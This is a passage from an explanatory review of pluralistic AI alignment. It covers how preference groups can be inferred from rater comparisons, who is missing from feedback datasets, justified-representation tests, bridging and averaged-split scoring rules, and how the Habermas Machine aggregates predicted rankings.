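| 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

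The middle column is the fairer comparison because the method itself was trained on equal groups, although the method looks best in the last column. The gains in the middle column range from about one to eight points, and most of them could be due to chance.

The method also has to compare rewards across groups, and people's choices don't determine how to do that. If developers add 5 to every score in one group's reward model, the differences between scores and the predicted choices stay the same, but the group may no longer look like the worst served. Developers therefore need a convention for putting the models on a common scale.

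Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, avoid part of this problem by minimising the largest regret:

regret(g) = (g's average reward from the model that suits g best) − (g's average reward from the shared model)

Adding 5 to all of a group's scores changes both terms equally, so the regret stays the same. Scale still matters, because a group whose members choose more consistently will have larger score differences, and so larger regrets.

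The method also lets people belong partly to several groups. If the two groups are equally common, the person with four choices counts as 90 percent in one group and 10 percent in the other, and their choices help train both models in those proportions. After a single choice, the split would be 64 to 36. An all-or-nothing assignment would discard this uncertainty about membership.

### When the data can reveal groups

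If each person makes only one choice between two answers, the data may not reveal groups, however many people take part. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which half the population likes long answers and the other half likes short ones equally strongly. Every comparison between a long and a short answer splits 50 to 50. A population with no preference about length would produce the same result, so no algorithm could tell the two populations apart. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) includes a similar proof, in which the combined choices of annotators with different preferences look like those of people with no preference.

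Letting each person choose among three answers can solve the problem. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, and each step toward a person's preferred length raises the score by 2. The shares choosing each answer are then:

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half prefer short, half prefer long | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| No preference | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The share of people who choose the medium answer now distinguishes the populations. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an earlier economics result that such choices determine the whole distribution of preferences if the number of people is unlimited and the answers vary enough. The proof also assumes that a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. Even then, one choice per person can be enough to detect two camps but not to tell reliably who belongs to which.

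Asking the same person twice also helps. If people who care about length pick their preferred length 90 percent of the time, two choices by one of them will match 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for people with no preference. Developers need to record which choices came from the same person, which anonymous data doesn't allow. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that repeated comparisons from any one user may be hard to get, even on a platform with a huge number of comparisons overall.

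An even split can also come from ties. A rater who thinks two answers are equally good but has to pick one leaves the same record as a rater with a firm preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when researchers can separate lasting differences between people from ties that a forced choice hides. Without that distinction, an algorithm could divide raters into groups over questions where they have no real preference.

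### How much data each person must supply

The number of comparisons needed depends on how consistently people follow their group's preference. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, the algorithm already knows what each group prefers, and every comparison is one on which they disagree. The chance of putting a person in the wrong group is then:

| Comparisons per person | Members follow their group 85% of the time | Members follow their group 65% of the time |
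|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 24% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 11% |

These are best cases, since in practice the groups agree on many comparisons and the algorithm has to learn their preferences at the same time.

Researchers often test their methods under conditions like those in the table's middle column. Gopinadh and colleagues programmed their simulated raters to be 80 to 85 percent consistent and had each judge 15 to 18 prompts. *CoPL* (2025) uses a harder test with sparser data. It divides 10,000 users into two or four constructed groups and gives each user 8 comparisons in the two-group version or 16 in the four-group version, drawn from 25,993 possible pairs. If the pairs were random, two users with 8 comparisons each would share one in only about 1 in 400 cases. The algorithm therefore has to learn from similarities between different prompts, but there are still groups to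 find because the researchers built them into the data.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models differences between choices without sorting anyone into groups. Ordinary DPO assumes that a given difference in score always has the same effect on a choice. MixDPO instead learns a range of strengths for that effect, so some choices are nearly automatic and others are nearly random. On PRISM, it improved the average result across demographic groups, with each group counted equally, even though the training used no group labels. But because every strength is positive, the model can represent people who prefer the same answer more or less firmly, but not one group that wants long answers and another that wants short ones.

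### Whether the groups last

An inferred group is most useful for training if its members still vote alike when the subject changes. The Uber discussion suggests that they may not, since a person's cluster revealed little about their views on regulation. The same annotator may also be very reliable on some kinds of prompts and much less so on others, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. The review lists as an open question the conditions under which researchers can recover differing preferences from sparse and noisy comparisons.

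Some apparent differences in preference aren't stable even within one person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave identical content scores between 15 and 90 points apart. That is a tiny fraction of the dataset's 68,371 ratings, but such inconsistency can be detected only when someone rates the same content twice. A clustering algorithm given only one rating per item would treat an unstable rating as evidence of what the person wants.

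The longest test of learned preferences covers two years. Kirk and colleagues represented each PRISM participant as a weighted mix of shared components, a looser form of clustering in which nobody belongs to just one group. Their personal model used weights learned from two-year-old ratings and barely beat the pooled model. Participants' preferences may have changed since then, or the original ratings may have been too few to capture them, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

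Simulated groups can't drift like this unless someone programs them to. They are also easy to name, because the researchers who built them know that one group prefers concise answers and another detailed ones. With real raters, developers have to read examples of what a cluster liked and guess what its members have in common, much as the organisers did in Taiwan. In their survey, Wu and Bodhwani distinguish such inferred groups from measured populations. If developers call a cluster "conservatives" because its members disliked certain answers about taxes, they still need to ask those people about their politics before claiming that the model serves conservatives well.

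## Who is left unrepresented?

A developer can check how well a model serves a group only if the group's members are in the data. Many people are left out. Some are never invited to rate anything, and some rate too little for the system to keep them in the data or assign them to a group. Others belong to a group with too few raters to count. Still others are assigned to a group that mostly disagrees with them, or differ from other people in a way that none of the groups captures.

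### Who gets asked

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compiled what early training studies had disclosed about their raters. In one Anthropic study, the 28 people who supplied more than 80 percent of the feedback all lived in the United States, and none was 55 or older. Of the 19 OpenAI raters who answered a survey, 74 percent were under 35. A DeepMind study recruited only in Britain.

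Newer public datasets draw on more people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM and with HH, an early public dataset from Anthropic:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Not in English | Countries | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 0% | United States | Mostly under 45 |
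| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% | 75, but about half the raters live in the US or UK | Half under 35, 7% aged 65 or over |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Balanced in a subset of 2,215 raters |

PRISM had 60 participants from Asia, where more than half the world's people live. Community Alignment adds many Indians but nobody from China or any African country. Other datasets are more lopsided. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one whose annotators were 89.1 percent male, with a median age of 26.

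These datasets are public, but companies also train on private ones. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that, according to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, data work platforms engage and manage the company's raters. An outsider can't learn from this how old the raters are or where they live.

Quality rules narrow the pool further. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of privacy judgments about AI agents, required raters to be at least 21, be fluent in English, hold a university degree, and have completed at least 200 earlier tasks on the recruitment site with a 99 percent approval rate. Each rule has an obvious purpose. But although the 599 raters came from more than 20 countries, the dataset includes no judgments from people without a degree.

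An experiment in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Samples of 100 Americans each picked the chatbot they rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how well that choice suited everyone else. When only men chose, the rest of the population tended to get a chatbot they liked less. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred samples of 100 white people to representative samples, even though the white samples' choices were worse for people who weren't white.

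Developers can also have an AI model guess what a person would prefer from a short profile. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, point out that these guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. They propose spending a limited budget of human labels where the guesses are worst. Their method scores the accuracy of each person's labels from 0 to 1. In one of their settings, it values a small improvement in proportion to

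(current score + 0.5)⁻⁶

so the same improvement counts about 7.5 times as much for someone at 0.5 as for someone at 0.9. With true labels for 20 percent of the comparisons, the trained models recovered 75 to 86 percent of the average accuracy they would otherwise have lost by relying on AI labels alone. The people and their preferences were synthetic, though, and the method can help only people who already have a profile in the system.

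### People who rate too little

Of PRISM's 1,500 participants, 104 filled in the opening survey but never had a conversation. PRISM's comparison of chatbots used only the 1,246 people who completed a balanced set of conversations, which left out 17 percent of the original participants. Polis also excludes people who cast fewer than seven votes.

The people who dropped out may have had different preferences from those who stayed, which would make their absence matter more. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters are short of time. Only 20 percent of them approve of long answers, compared with 80 percent of the other 70, so overall approval is 62 percent. If 20 of the busy raters stop before reaching the minimum, approval rises to 72.5 percent without anyone changing their mind.

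Lowering the minimum would keep more people, but the system would have less information about each of them. To get a variety of raters, *PrivacyAlign* had each person judge only six samples, which would be too few to place them on a Polis map. Community Alignment has a median of 67 comparisons per rater and PRISM has 19. HH doesn't show which choices came from the same person. Kirk and colleagues note in *PRISM-X* that most early preference datasets have the same gap, so developers can't use them to infer groups of like-minded raters.

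### People the groups don't capture

PRISM let participants describe their religion in their own words. Five of the 1,500 were Hindus and 31 were Muslims. In a group of five, each vote changes the approval rate by 20 points, so designers have good reason to merge small groups. Combining the Hindus with the dataset's Buddhists, Sikhs and followers of folk religions would create a group of 27. An answer that every Hindu rejected and everyone else in the group approved would still have an approval rate of 81 percent.

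Merging therefore gives the five Hindus a group, but one in which the other members outvote them. Members of much larger groups can also be outvoted, such as the rural minority in a country where city residents largely determine the approval rate. Separate urban and rural groups can help in that case, because the people who disagree with the majority live in the same kind of place.

People are harder to help when the same disagreements exist within every group. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about everyday chatbot requests, such as help with writing or travel. Participants chose among responses that expressed different values, for example religious comfort or secular advice after a loss. Preferences varied widely within each country, but their overall spread was similar across countries, so grouping participants by country would have missed most of their disagreement.

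Suppose 70 percent of people in each of five countries lean secular and 30 percent lean traditional. If the groups are countries, an answer that pleases every secular person and no traditional one still scores 70 percent under the minimum rule. Dividing each country into regions wouldn't change this score if the traditional minority were spread evenly across them.

An algorithm could find this division in the ratings only if the answers people rated differed in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual method, drawing four answers from a model independently, often fails to provide such answers. On average, only 15 percent of the sets had a response that expressed traditional values, and 30 percent had one that put economic and physical security first. When the researchers told a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, those figures rose to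 60 and 53 percent.

They also tested what models could learn from each kind of data, using GPT-4o to pick the response that best fitted a given value. Models fine-tuned on the usual options were barely more likely to express that value than the original models. Those trained on the more varied options beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. So people can rate hundreds of answers without revealing how their preferences differ from other people's, if they never see an answer they would have preferred.

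### A test that needs no named groups

Justified representation is a way to check for some of these omissions without naming any groups. It comes from the theory of committee elections, where voters approve as many candidates as they like. If n people vote and the system selects k items, a set of people has a claim when it contains at least

n / k

people who all approve some item in common. The selection satisfies justified representation if every set with a claim has at least one member who approves something selected. When a system picks eight comments for 300 people, for instance, any 38 people who approve the same comment have a claim.

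Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, apply this test to online comments. They point out that it needs no data on race, religion or party, and that the relevant groups can change with the subject. People who agree about a city budget may not agree about basketball. But the test doesn't account for people who never voted, and it doesn't guarantee representation for very small groups.

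The test also requires little for the groups that do have a claim. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 24 voters and four places, where six people are enough for a claim. One candidate has too few supporters to deserve a place, yet any committee that includes this candidate passes the test. This can happen if there are four separate groups of six and one member of each supports the candidate. The other three places could then go to candidates nobody likes, leaving 20 of the 24 voters with nothing.

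A stricter version requires the selection to include something for every member of each group with a claim. This isn't always possible. Chingoma and colleagues describe a case with 12 voters and three places in which four candidates each have enough supporters for a claim, but no three of them satisfy all of those supporters. In their experiments, though, the stricter version could often be met.

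### Ten people with nothing

Bridging can fail even the weaker test. In an example from Revel and colleagues, a platform has to choose three of five comments for 12 people in two groups of six:

| Comment | First group | Second group | Lowest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1 of 6 each | 1 of 6 each | 17% each |

The minimum rule selects comments 3, 4 and 5. The same two people, one from each group, approve all three, and the other ten approve none of them. With 12 people and three places, four people are enough to claim a place, so each group's favorite should have been selected. Simply counting approvals would have selected comments 1 and 2, and everyone would have approved at least one selected comment.

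The plain product rule makes the same choice as the minimum rule, since any number multiplied by zero is zero. Polis would rank comments 1 and 2 higher, but only because it adds small constants (1 and 2) to its vote counts, which have a large effect in tiny groups. With 600 people in each group and the same proportions, Polis would choose the other three comments, as the product and minimum rules do.

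### The campus-protest experiment

Revel and colleagues then looked at how often this happens with real comments. They used two Remesh sessions from the summer of 2024, each with about 300 people from a representative sample of Americans. Participants answered ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble, and voted on one another's answers. The researchers sorted participants into left, center and right groups by their self-reported politics, and used the minimum rule to select eight comments for each question.

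On average, 15 percent of people approved none of the eight selected comments, with the share ranging from 5 to 28 percent. The selection satisfied justified representation on five of the ten questions. Selecting the most popular comments instead left out 18 percent of people and satisfied justified representation on three questions.

The researchers then added justified representation as a requirement. Their algorithm looks for comments with enough support among people who approve none of the comments selected so far, and adds the one with the most support among them. It repeats this until no comment has enough support, then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments. This cut the average share of people who approved none of the selected comments from 15 to 4 percent, and lowered the total bridging score of the selection by about 6 percent on average.

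For example, when the question was how to limit inappropriate protests, the first two comments the algorithm added were "Crowd control; dialogue" and a call for body searches, metal detectors and a strong police presence. The comments selected by the minimum rule itself included one that called the question ridiculous.

Requiring justified representation probably explains only part of the improvement. Even on the five questions where bridging already met that requirement, the algorithm reduced the share of people left unrepresented from about 10 percent to about 3 percent, because it starts with comments that reach many people. The requirement doesn't demand this, so a developer who met it with another algorithm might see a smaller improvement.

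Another reason for caution is that Remesh predicted most of the votes, and Revel and colleagues counted a predicted chance of agreement above 50 percent as approval. They also tried a text classifier that favors qualities such as compassion and reasoning. It used no votes, yet its selections passed the test on all ten questions. They suggest that comments with these qualities may appeal to a wider range of people, but also that Remesh may simply predict more agreement with longer comments, which the classifier tends to score highly.

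In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) reanalysed six of the questions with five political groups instead of three. On the two most divisive questions, bridging left fewer people out than popularity did, but usually more than methods designed for representation. They found the same pattern in data from a British online citizens' assembly. Participants' votes there were complete, so predicted votes are unlikely to explain the whole result.

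Hafid and colleagues also object that one or two popular comments can satisfy justified representation, so any comments can fill the remaining places. They prefer a balanced version, which assigns each person to one selected comment and gives each comment about the same number of people. With eight comments and 300 people, each comment would have to represent 37 or 38 people.

### What representation can cost

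The loss can be much larger than 6 percent. In the 12-person example, the three comments that the minimum rule selects have a total score of 3/6. Justified representation requires comments 1 and 2, which score zero, leaving room for only one other comment and reducing the total to 1/6. The first total is three times the second, and Revel and colleagues prove that with k places this ratio can never exceed k. With ten places, the requirement could reduce the bridging score by as much as nine-tenths.

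The limit is much lower when people form a few clusters, each with at least one comment that all its members approve. If there are c clusters, and c is smaller than k, one such comment from each is enough to give everyone something. The other k − c places can go to the comments with the highest bridging scores, so the ratio is at most

k / (k − c)

With eight places, the limit is 1.33 for two clusters and 1.6 for three. The limit is 3 in the 12-person example, which also has two clusters but only three places.

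Real clusters rarely agree unanimously. Revel and colleagues prove a similar but looser limit for clusters whose members tend to rank comments alike. In the protest data, the algorithm never needed more than two comments to satisfy every claim, which left at least six places for bridging. These comments also had some support in all three political groups, so they reduced the total less than comments with a score of zero would have.

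### Is bridging supposed to represent everyone?

A defender of bridging could reply that this criticism applies the wrong standard, because bridging is meant to find what people on different sides can accept. A comment that only one side likes isn't common ground, however large that side is. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, noting that a set of statements can protect minorities even if no statement in it is shared by everyone.

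The reply is convincing for cases like the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' joint demands, which would not have served their purpose if they had included each side's favorite grievances. It is less convincing when the output is meant to report what the public thinks. A summary of a debate should include a view that a third of people hold, even if the other two-thirds dislike it.

The reply also doesn't justify the choice in the 12-person example, because comments that five-sixths of each group don't approve aren't common ground either. The minimum rule only ranks the available comments, so it selects the top three however low their scores are. A pass mark would prevent this, and the result would then be that the two groups have no common ground among these five comments. Community Notes has a pass mark and often shows no note, but a chatbot usually has to say something.

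### From several comments to one answer

Justified representation protects people by giving different comments to different groups. A chatbot normally gives one answer at a time, so k is 1 and a group needs

n / 1 = n

members to have a claim, which means everybody. Even if everyone approved the same answer, the test would require only that at least one person approve the one selected. A guarantee that protected any 38 people out of 300 when there were eight comments therefore protects almost nobody when there is one answer.

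A model could vary its answers from one occasion to the next so that everyone liked some of them, but each person sees only the answers to their own questions. Someone who wants secular advice gains nothing if the model gives it to another person who wanted a prayer. An answer that includes several viewpoints is closer to a set of comments, but people have to accept or reject it as a whole, and some will reject it because of a part they dislike.

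Choosing one model for everyone raises the same difficulty. In PRISM's American sample, the best chatbot had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with up to three others. Whichever chatbot a developer chose, most people would often have preferred another.

The test could apply to a constitution like the one in Collective Constitutional AI, because it is a set of principles. With 1,002 participants and 95 principles, any 11 people who agreed with the same statement would have a claim to representation. The published principles almost certainly passed the test, because each had broad support in both clusters and nearly everyone must have approved at least one. As with bridging, though, the guarantee would cover only the choice of principles, not the model's answers.

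The training procedure would also have to change. A reward model scores each answer separately, regardless of which people other answers have already satisfied. To reward representation, developers would have to score a batch of answers together, and they would still have to decide who sees which answer.

Chooi and colleagues propose a guarantee designed for a single statement. It allows a coalition of people to block a statement if they all prefer enough of the alternatives to it. The preferred alternatives must make up more than

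1 − (coalition's share of the people) + ε

of everything the system might have written, where ε is a small margin. If ε is zero, a coalition of 30 percent can block a statement when its members all rank more than 70 percent of the alternatives above it. The rule needs no fixed groups, and some statement always survives if ε is above zero. It lets minorities avoid what they like least, but doesn't promise them anything they approve.

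The guarantee also depends on which alternatives the system is likely to write. If a model insults a minority in 1 percent of its drafts and is neutral in the rest, even a small minority can block the insults, because its members prefer nearly all the alternatives. But if almost every draft takes a secular view, traditional people who make up 30 percent of the public can't block a secular draft, because too few of the alternatives are traditional. Chooi and colleagues accept that someone must choose a source of alternatives that most people find acceptable.

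## Can agreement be rewarded without one fixed set of groups?

The winning statement on Polis can change when the software draws three clusters instead of two, and the winner on Remesh can change when organisers list different groups. Blair and colleagues argue that both platforms are weak in scoring every statement on a single division of participants into groups. They propose scoring each statement on many different divisions and averaging the results. Other researchers use individual people's rankings or votes instead of groups.

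### Every comment divides people

In Blair and colleagues' method, the partitions come from the votes. Each comment on a platform divides the participants into people who approve it and people who don't. To score an output x, the method takes each comment y in turn, looks at how x does on both sides of that divide, and averages over all m comments:

score(x) = (1/m) × sum over all comments y of b(a₁, a₂, w)

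Here a₁ is x's approval rate among the people who approve y, a₂ is its approval rate among everyone else, and w is the share of people who approve y. The function b can be any rule that turns these three numbers into a score, such as the minimum rule. If y calls for banning cars from the city center, x does well on that split only if both supporters and opponents of the ban approve x. The groups depend on y, so two people who are on the same side about cars can be on opposite sides when y is about taxes.

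Blair and colleagues illustrate the formula with six people. The first four approve x, while the first and fifth approve y. The approval rate for x is 1/2 among y's two approvers and 3/4 among the other four people. The minimum rule therefore gives x a score of 0.5 on this split, and the product rule gives it 0.375.

Three conditions single out this family of scores. Additivity requires that the score for two combined sets of comments be the average of their separate scores, weighted by the number of comments in each. Anonymity requires that the score depend only on the votes, not on who cast them. Homogeneity requires that copying every voter the same number of times leave the score unchanged.

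The proof uses additivity to split the comments into ever smaller sets, until the score is a plain average of scores on single comments. Anonymity means the score on a single comment can depend only on how many people approve both x and y, only x, only y, or neither. By homogeneity, these counts matter only as shares of the population, and those shares contain the same information as a₁, a₂ and w.

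Few people would object to anonymity or homogeneity, but additivity is harder to accept because it averages across many splits and gives every comment the same weight. A designer who wanted to judge each output by its worst split would have to reject additivity.

### Two ways to score a split

The first of the two scores that Blair and colleagues recommend is called pairwise disagreement:

b = 4 × (w × a₁) × ((1 − w) × a₂)

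The two terms in parentheses are x's approvers on each side of the split, as shares of the whole population. Their product is proportional to the number of pairs of people who both approve x but disagree about y, and the 4 makes the highest possible score 1. In the six-person example, the first person disagrees about y with the second, third and fourth, so there are three pairs and the score is 4 × 3/36, or 1/3.

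You can also count in the other order. Instead of asking how many pairs each comment divides, ask how many comments divide each pair. The total is the same, so for n people:

score(x) = (4/n²) × sum over pairs of x's approvers of (share of comments on which the pair disagrees)

An output scores well if many people approve of it and those people often disagree about other things. This closely matches the informal idea of bridging, and the second formula doesn't use groups.

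Unlike the product rule, pairwise disagreement ignores which side the people who disapprove are on. Suppose 30 people on each side of a split approve an output. The product rule gives it 0.43 if the sides have 70 and 30 members, but 0.36 if they have 50 each. Pairwise disagreement gives it 0.36 both times, because each side has 30 approvers in both cases. Blair and colleagues chose this score because they see arguments both for and against counting where the disapprovers are.

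Popularity has a strong effect on this score, which equals

2 × (approval rate)² × (average disagreement between two approvers)

For example, one output might have 60 percent approval from people who disagree on 25 percent of comments, while another has 40 percent approval from people who disagree on 40 percent. When the approval rate is squared, the more popular output scores higher, at 0.18 to 0.13. Blair and colleagues also describe a "harmonic" version that doesn't square the approval rate, and it scores the less popular output higher, at 0.32 to 0.30.

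Their other recommended score is the p-mean:

b = [w × a₁^p + (1 − w) × a₂^p]^(1/p)

This is the same kind of adjustable parameter Bakker and colleagues used for individuals, with p equal to 1 − α and each side weighted by its size. Blair and colleagues set it to its extreme, the minimum rule, in their main tests.

### What changed in the French elections

The researchers compared the scores on approval votes from the French presidential elections of 2002 (2,597 voters and 16 candidates) and 2007 (2,836 voters and 12 candidates). The candidates served both as the outputs to score and as the comments that divide people. There were no missing votes, so differences between the rankings reflect the scores themselves. The table shows where some of the candidates ranked:

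| Candidate | Approval | Pairwise disagreement | Minimum rule on each split | Polis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayrou, 2007 | 47% | 1st | 1st | 11th |
| Royal, 2007 | 41% | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Jospin, 2002 | 40% | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Chirac, 2002 | 36% | 2nd | 4th | 5th |
| Bayrou, 2002 | 33% | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Chevènement, 2002 | 30% | 4th | 1st | 1st |

In 2007 the Polis method ranked Bayrou, a centrist, second to last. Bayrou did better on both approval and diversity of support than the candidate it ranked first, who had a 43 percent approval rate and supporters who disagreed with one another less.

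Blair and colleagues blame the particular clusters that the algorithm found. Votes on Bayrou may have helped to form those clusters. Polis maps people by the votes that vary most, and a vote varies most when it splits people nearly in half, as the vote on Bayrou did. If one cluster consisted largely of people who hadn't approved him, his approval rate there would be low, and so would his product. In the new method, the vote on a candidate creates only one of the 12 splits, and that split gives every candidate zero under both scores.

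The 2002 results are less clear-cut. The minimum rule and Polis both chose Chevènement, while pairwise disagreement chose Jospin, who had more supporters but a less varied group of them. Pairwise disagreement squares the approval rates, which gave Jospin an advantage of about 1.8 to 1. The average disagreement among a candidate's approvers ranged only from roughly 0.22 to 0.30, so Chevènement's more varied support couldn't make up the difference. There is no independent record of which candidate bridged French voters, so choosing between the results depends on how much popularity should count.

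Blair and colleagues also tested three smaller elections with 60 to 82 voters, two for posters and one for university tutorials. The rankings mostly agreed, and in two of the three elections every score had the same winner. Bayrou's fall to 11th place shows how badly a single partition can fail, but such failures may not be common.

### What happens when most votes are missing

To test the effect of missing votes, the researchers hid some of the French votes, recalculated each ranking, and compared it with the ranking the same method produced from complete votes. They did this 20 times at each of 19 levels, keeping between 5 and 95 percent of the votes.

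When researchers hid votes at random, both new scores kept nearly the same order, while the Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half the votes remained. They then imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show people, favoring those that are new, have high approval, or would move a voter far from the middle of the map. With few votes left, the Polis rankings from both elections tended to run opposite to the rankings based on all the votes, while the new scores stayed stable.

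The median share of votes observed in a public collection of Polis data is 15.5 percent, which is in the range where the Polis ranking did badly. Blair and colleagues suggest that Polis is fragile because it depends entirely on one clustering step. Averaging over many splits limits how much any one split can distort the ranking.

Stability under these conditions may not carry over to small conversations. To estimate approval of x on each side of the split created by y, the method needs people who voted on both. If each person voted on 15 percent of items, chosen independently, about 58 of the 2,597 voters from 2002 would have voted on any given pair. A Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage had 339 participants and 15.7 percent of the possible votes, so the same calculation gives about eight people who voted on both comments in a typical pair. Approval rates from eight people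 divided into two sides are very rough, and the minimum rule tends to give scores that are too low when rates are noisy.

Blair and colleagues also prove how many participants are enough to estimate a score reliably. The number grows slowly with the number of comments but quickly as votes become scarcer. For a conversation like Seattle's, their formula for the minimum rule gives nearly six million people to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, and they rely on the experiments to argue that far fewer are enough in practice.

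In the Seattle conversation, the three methods each picked a different winner from 54 comments. The minimum rule chose a statement that no business should pay less than a livable wage, which had 63 percent approval. Pairwise disagreement chose one that called the new wage a good but imperfect start, which had 72 percent. Polis chose one that expressed worry about higher prices, which had 59 percent. A model trained to write like the winners would learn a different attitude to the minimum wage depending on which method was used.

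### Whoever supplies the comments sets the weights

Averaging over comments removes the need to pick one partition, but the mix of comments now determines how much each divide counts. Take the 100 raters from the first section, where left and right disagree about answer B, young and old disagree about answer A, and everyone is lukewarm about C. Suppose they have also voted on four comments. Three of these split them exactly by party and one splits them exactly by age. Under the minimum rule, A scores 60 on each party split and 40 on the age split:

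A = (60 + 60 + 60 + 40) / 4 = 55

B = (40 + 40 + 40 + 60) / 4 = 45

C = (50 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 50

The result depends on the comments even though nobody changes their mind about any answer:

| Comments | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three on party, one on age | 55 | 45 | 50 | A |
| One on party, three on age | 45 | 55 | 50 | B |
| Two on party, two on age | 50 | 50 | 50 | All tie |
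| Four, each approved by a different cell | 46.7 | 46.7 | 50 | C |

In the last row, one comment appeals only to the young left, another only to the old left, and so on. Each answer can therefore still win, as it could when designers chose the partition directly. Pairwise disagreement has the same problem. It gives A 0.35 and B 0.33 with three party comments, but A 0.33 and B 0.35 with three age comments.

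If a share s of the comments divides people by party and the rest divide them by age, A scores 40 + 20s and B scores 60 − 20s, so A beats both B and C as soon as more than half the comments divide people by party. Because additivity weights each set of comments by how many it contains, three paraphrases of the same comment count three times.

Blair and colleagues recognise that their approach depends on the comments accurately reflecting how opinion divides. They expect this to hold on platforms like Polis, because contentious issues attract more comments and moderators remove irrelevant ones. This defense is reasonable when many people each write a few comments, but weaker when a handful of participants write most of them or when developers write the comments themselves.

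Their proposed remedy is to weight comments by how substantial they are instead of equally. Moderators or a language model would rate each comment, and platitudes and off-topic remarks would get less weight than clear, relevant ideas. This would help with junk comments, but it wouldn't settle how much age should matter compared with party. If all four comments in the first row are equally substantial, A still wins. For B to win, someone would have to give the age comment more than three times the weight of each party comment, and would then be deciding which divide matters.

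Averaging is still better than relying on one clustering. With 54 comments, one misleading split would move a score by less than two points out of 100. The weights are also easier to inspect than a cluster, since anyone can read the list of comments.

Blair and colleagues only ranked existing items, so using such a score to train a model would take an extra step. The model may write something new, so developers could recruit a panel, record its votes on a list of comments, and train another model to predict which panel members would approve a new draft. The list of comments would then be part of the reward.

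### Predicting each person's ranking

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for writing statements that a group can endorse, does not divide the group into subgroups when it chooses among drafts. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants usually discussed a question in groups of about five, and each wrote a short opinion in private.

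One language model writes candidate statements based on these opinions. For each participant, a second model, called a personalised reward model, reads their opinion and predicts how they would rank the candidates. The system then combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule. According to Chooi and colleagues, each of these simulated elections chooses one of 16 candidates. The participants themselves then rank four such winners, and the same rule picks one. They write criticisms of it, and the system repeats the process with revised statements.

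The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other candidate wins. If the majorities form a circle, with P beating Q, Q beating R and R beating P, the method in effect ignores the weakest majority. The method needs only each person's ranking of the candidates, whereas the earlier system by Bakker and colleagues combined predictions of how strongly people would agree. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call it questionable to weigh one person's strength of feeling against another's, and warn that people could gain influence by exaggerating.

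Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were other participants, trained for the task and offered a bonus, and they wrote somewhat shorter statements. People still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the endorsements.

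With the Schulze method, unlike with mean-split scores, adding exact copies of a candidate doesn't change which position wins. Chooi and colleagues think this can be harmful. If 99 drafts are neutral and interchangeable and one insults a minority, the insulting draft wins as soon as 51 percent prefer it, because the neutral drafts count as one option.

Their own guarantee would let the minority block the insult. To find a statement that satisfies it, they draw many statements from a model, pick a person at random and remove that person's least favorite, then repeat with another random person until one statement is left. No step requires a list of groups. They tested a related veto method on 100 simulated people and 100 statements about each of six political topics, and measured how much extra margin the winner needed before no coalition could block it. On abortion, the average extra margin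 was 0.001 for the veto method, 0.011 for Schulze and 0.061 for a random statement. In these simulations, Schulze seldom chose a statement that a sizeable minority could have blocked, although the Schulze rule doesn't guarantee this.

The choice of candidate statements can matter more than the choice of voting rule. When Chooi and colleagues asked a language model for a common-ground statement on abortion, giving it only the topic, the statement's average margin was 0.010 for the mixed population and 0.278 for a population of simulated conservatives. No voting rule can fix this if every candidate comes from a model whose common-ground statements are far from the voters' own middle ground. Tessler and colleagues excluded identical candidates from the Habermas Machine but did nothing else to make them diverse.

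Accuracy can also differ between people. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences over the statements instead of asking for them. Tessler and colleagues warn that its predictions may be worse for people who express themselves less clearly or don't write in standard English. Such a person still has one vote in the simulated election, but the system may cast it for the wrong statement. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

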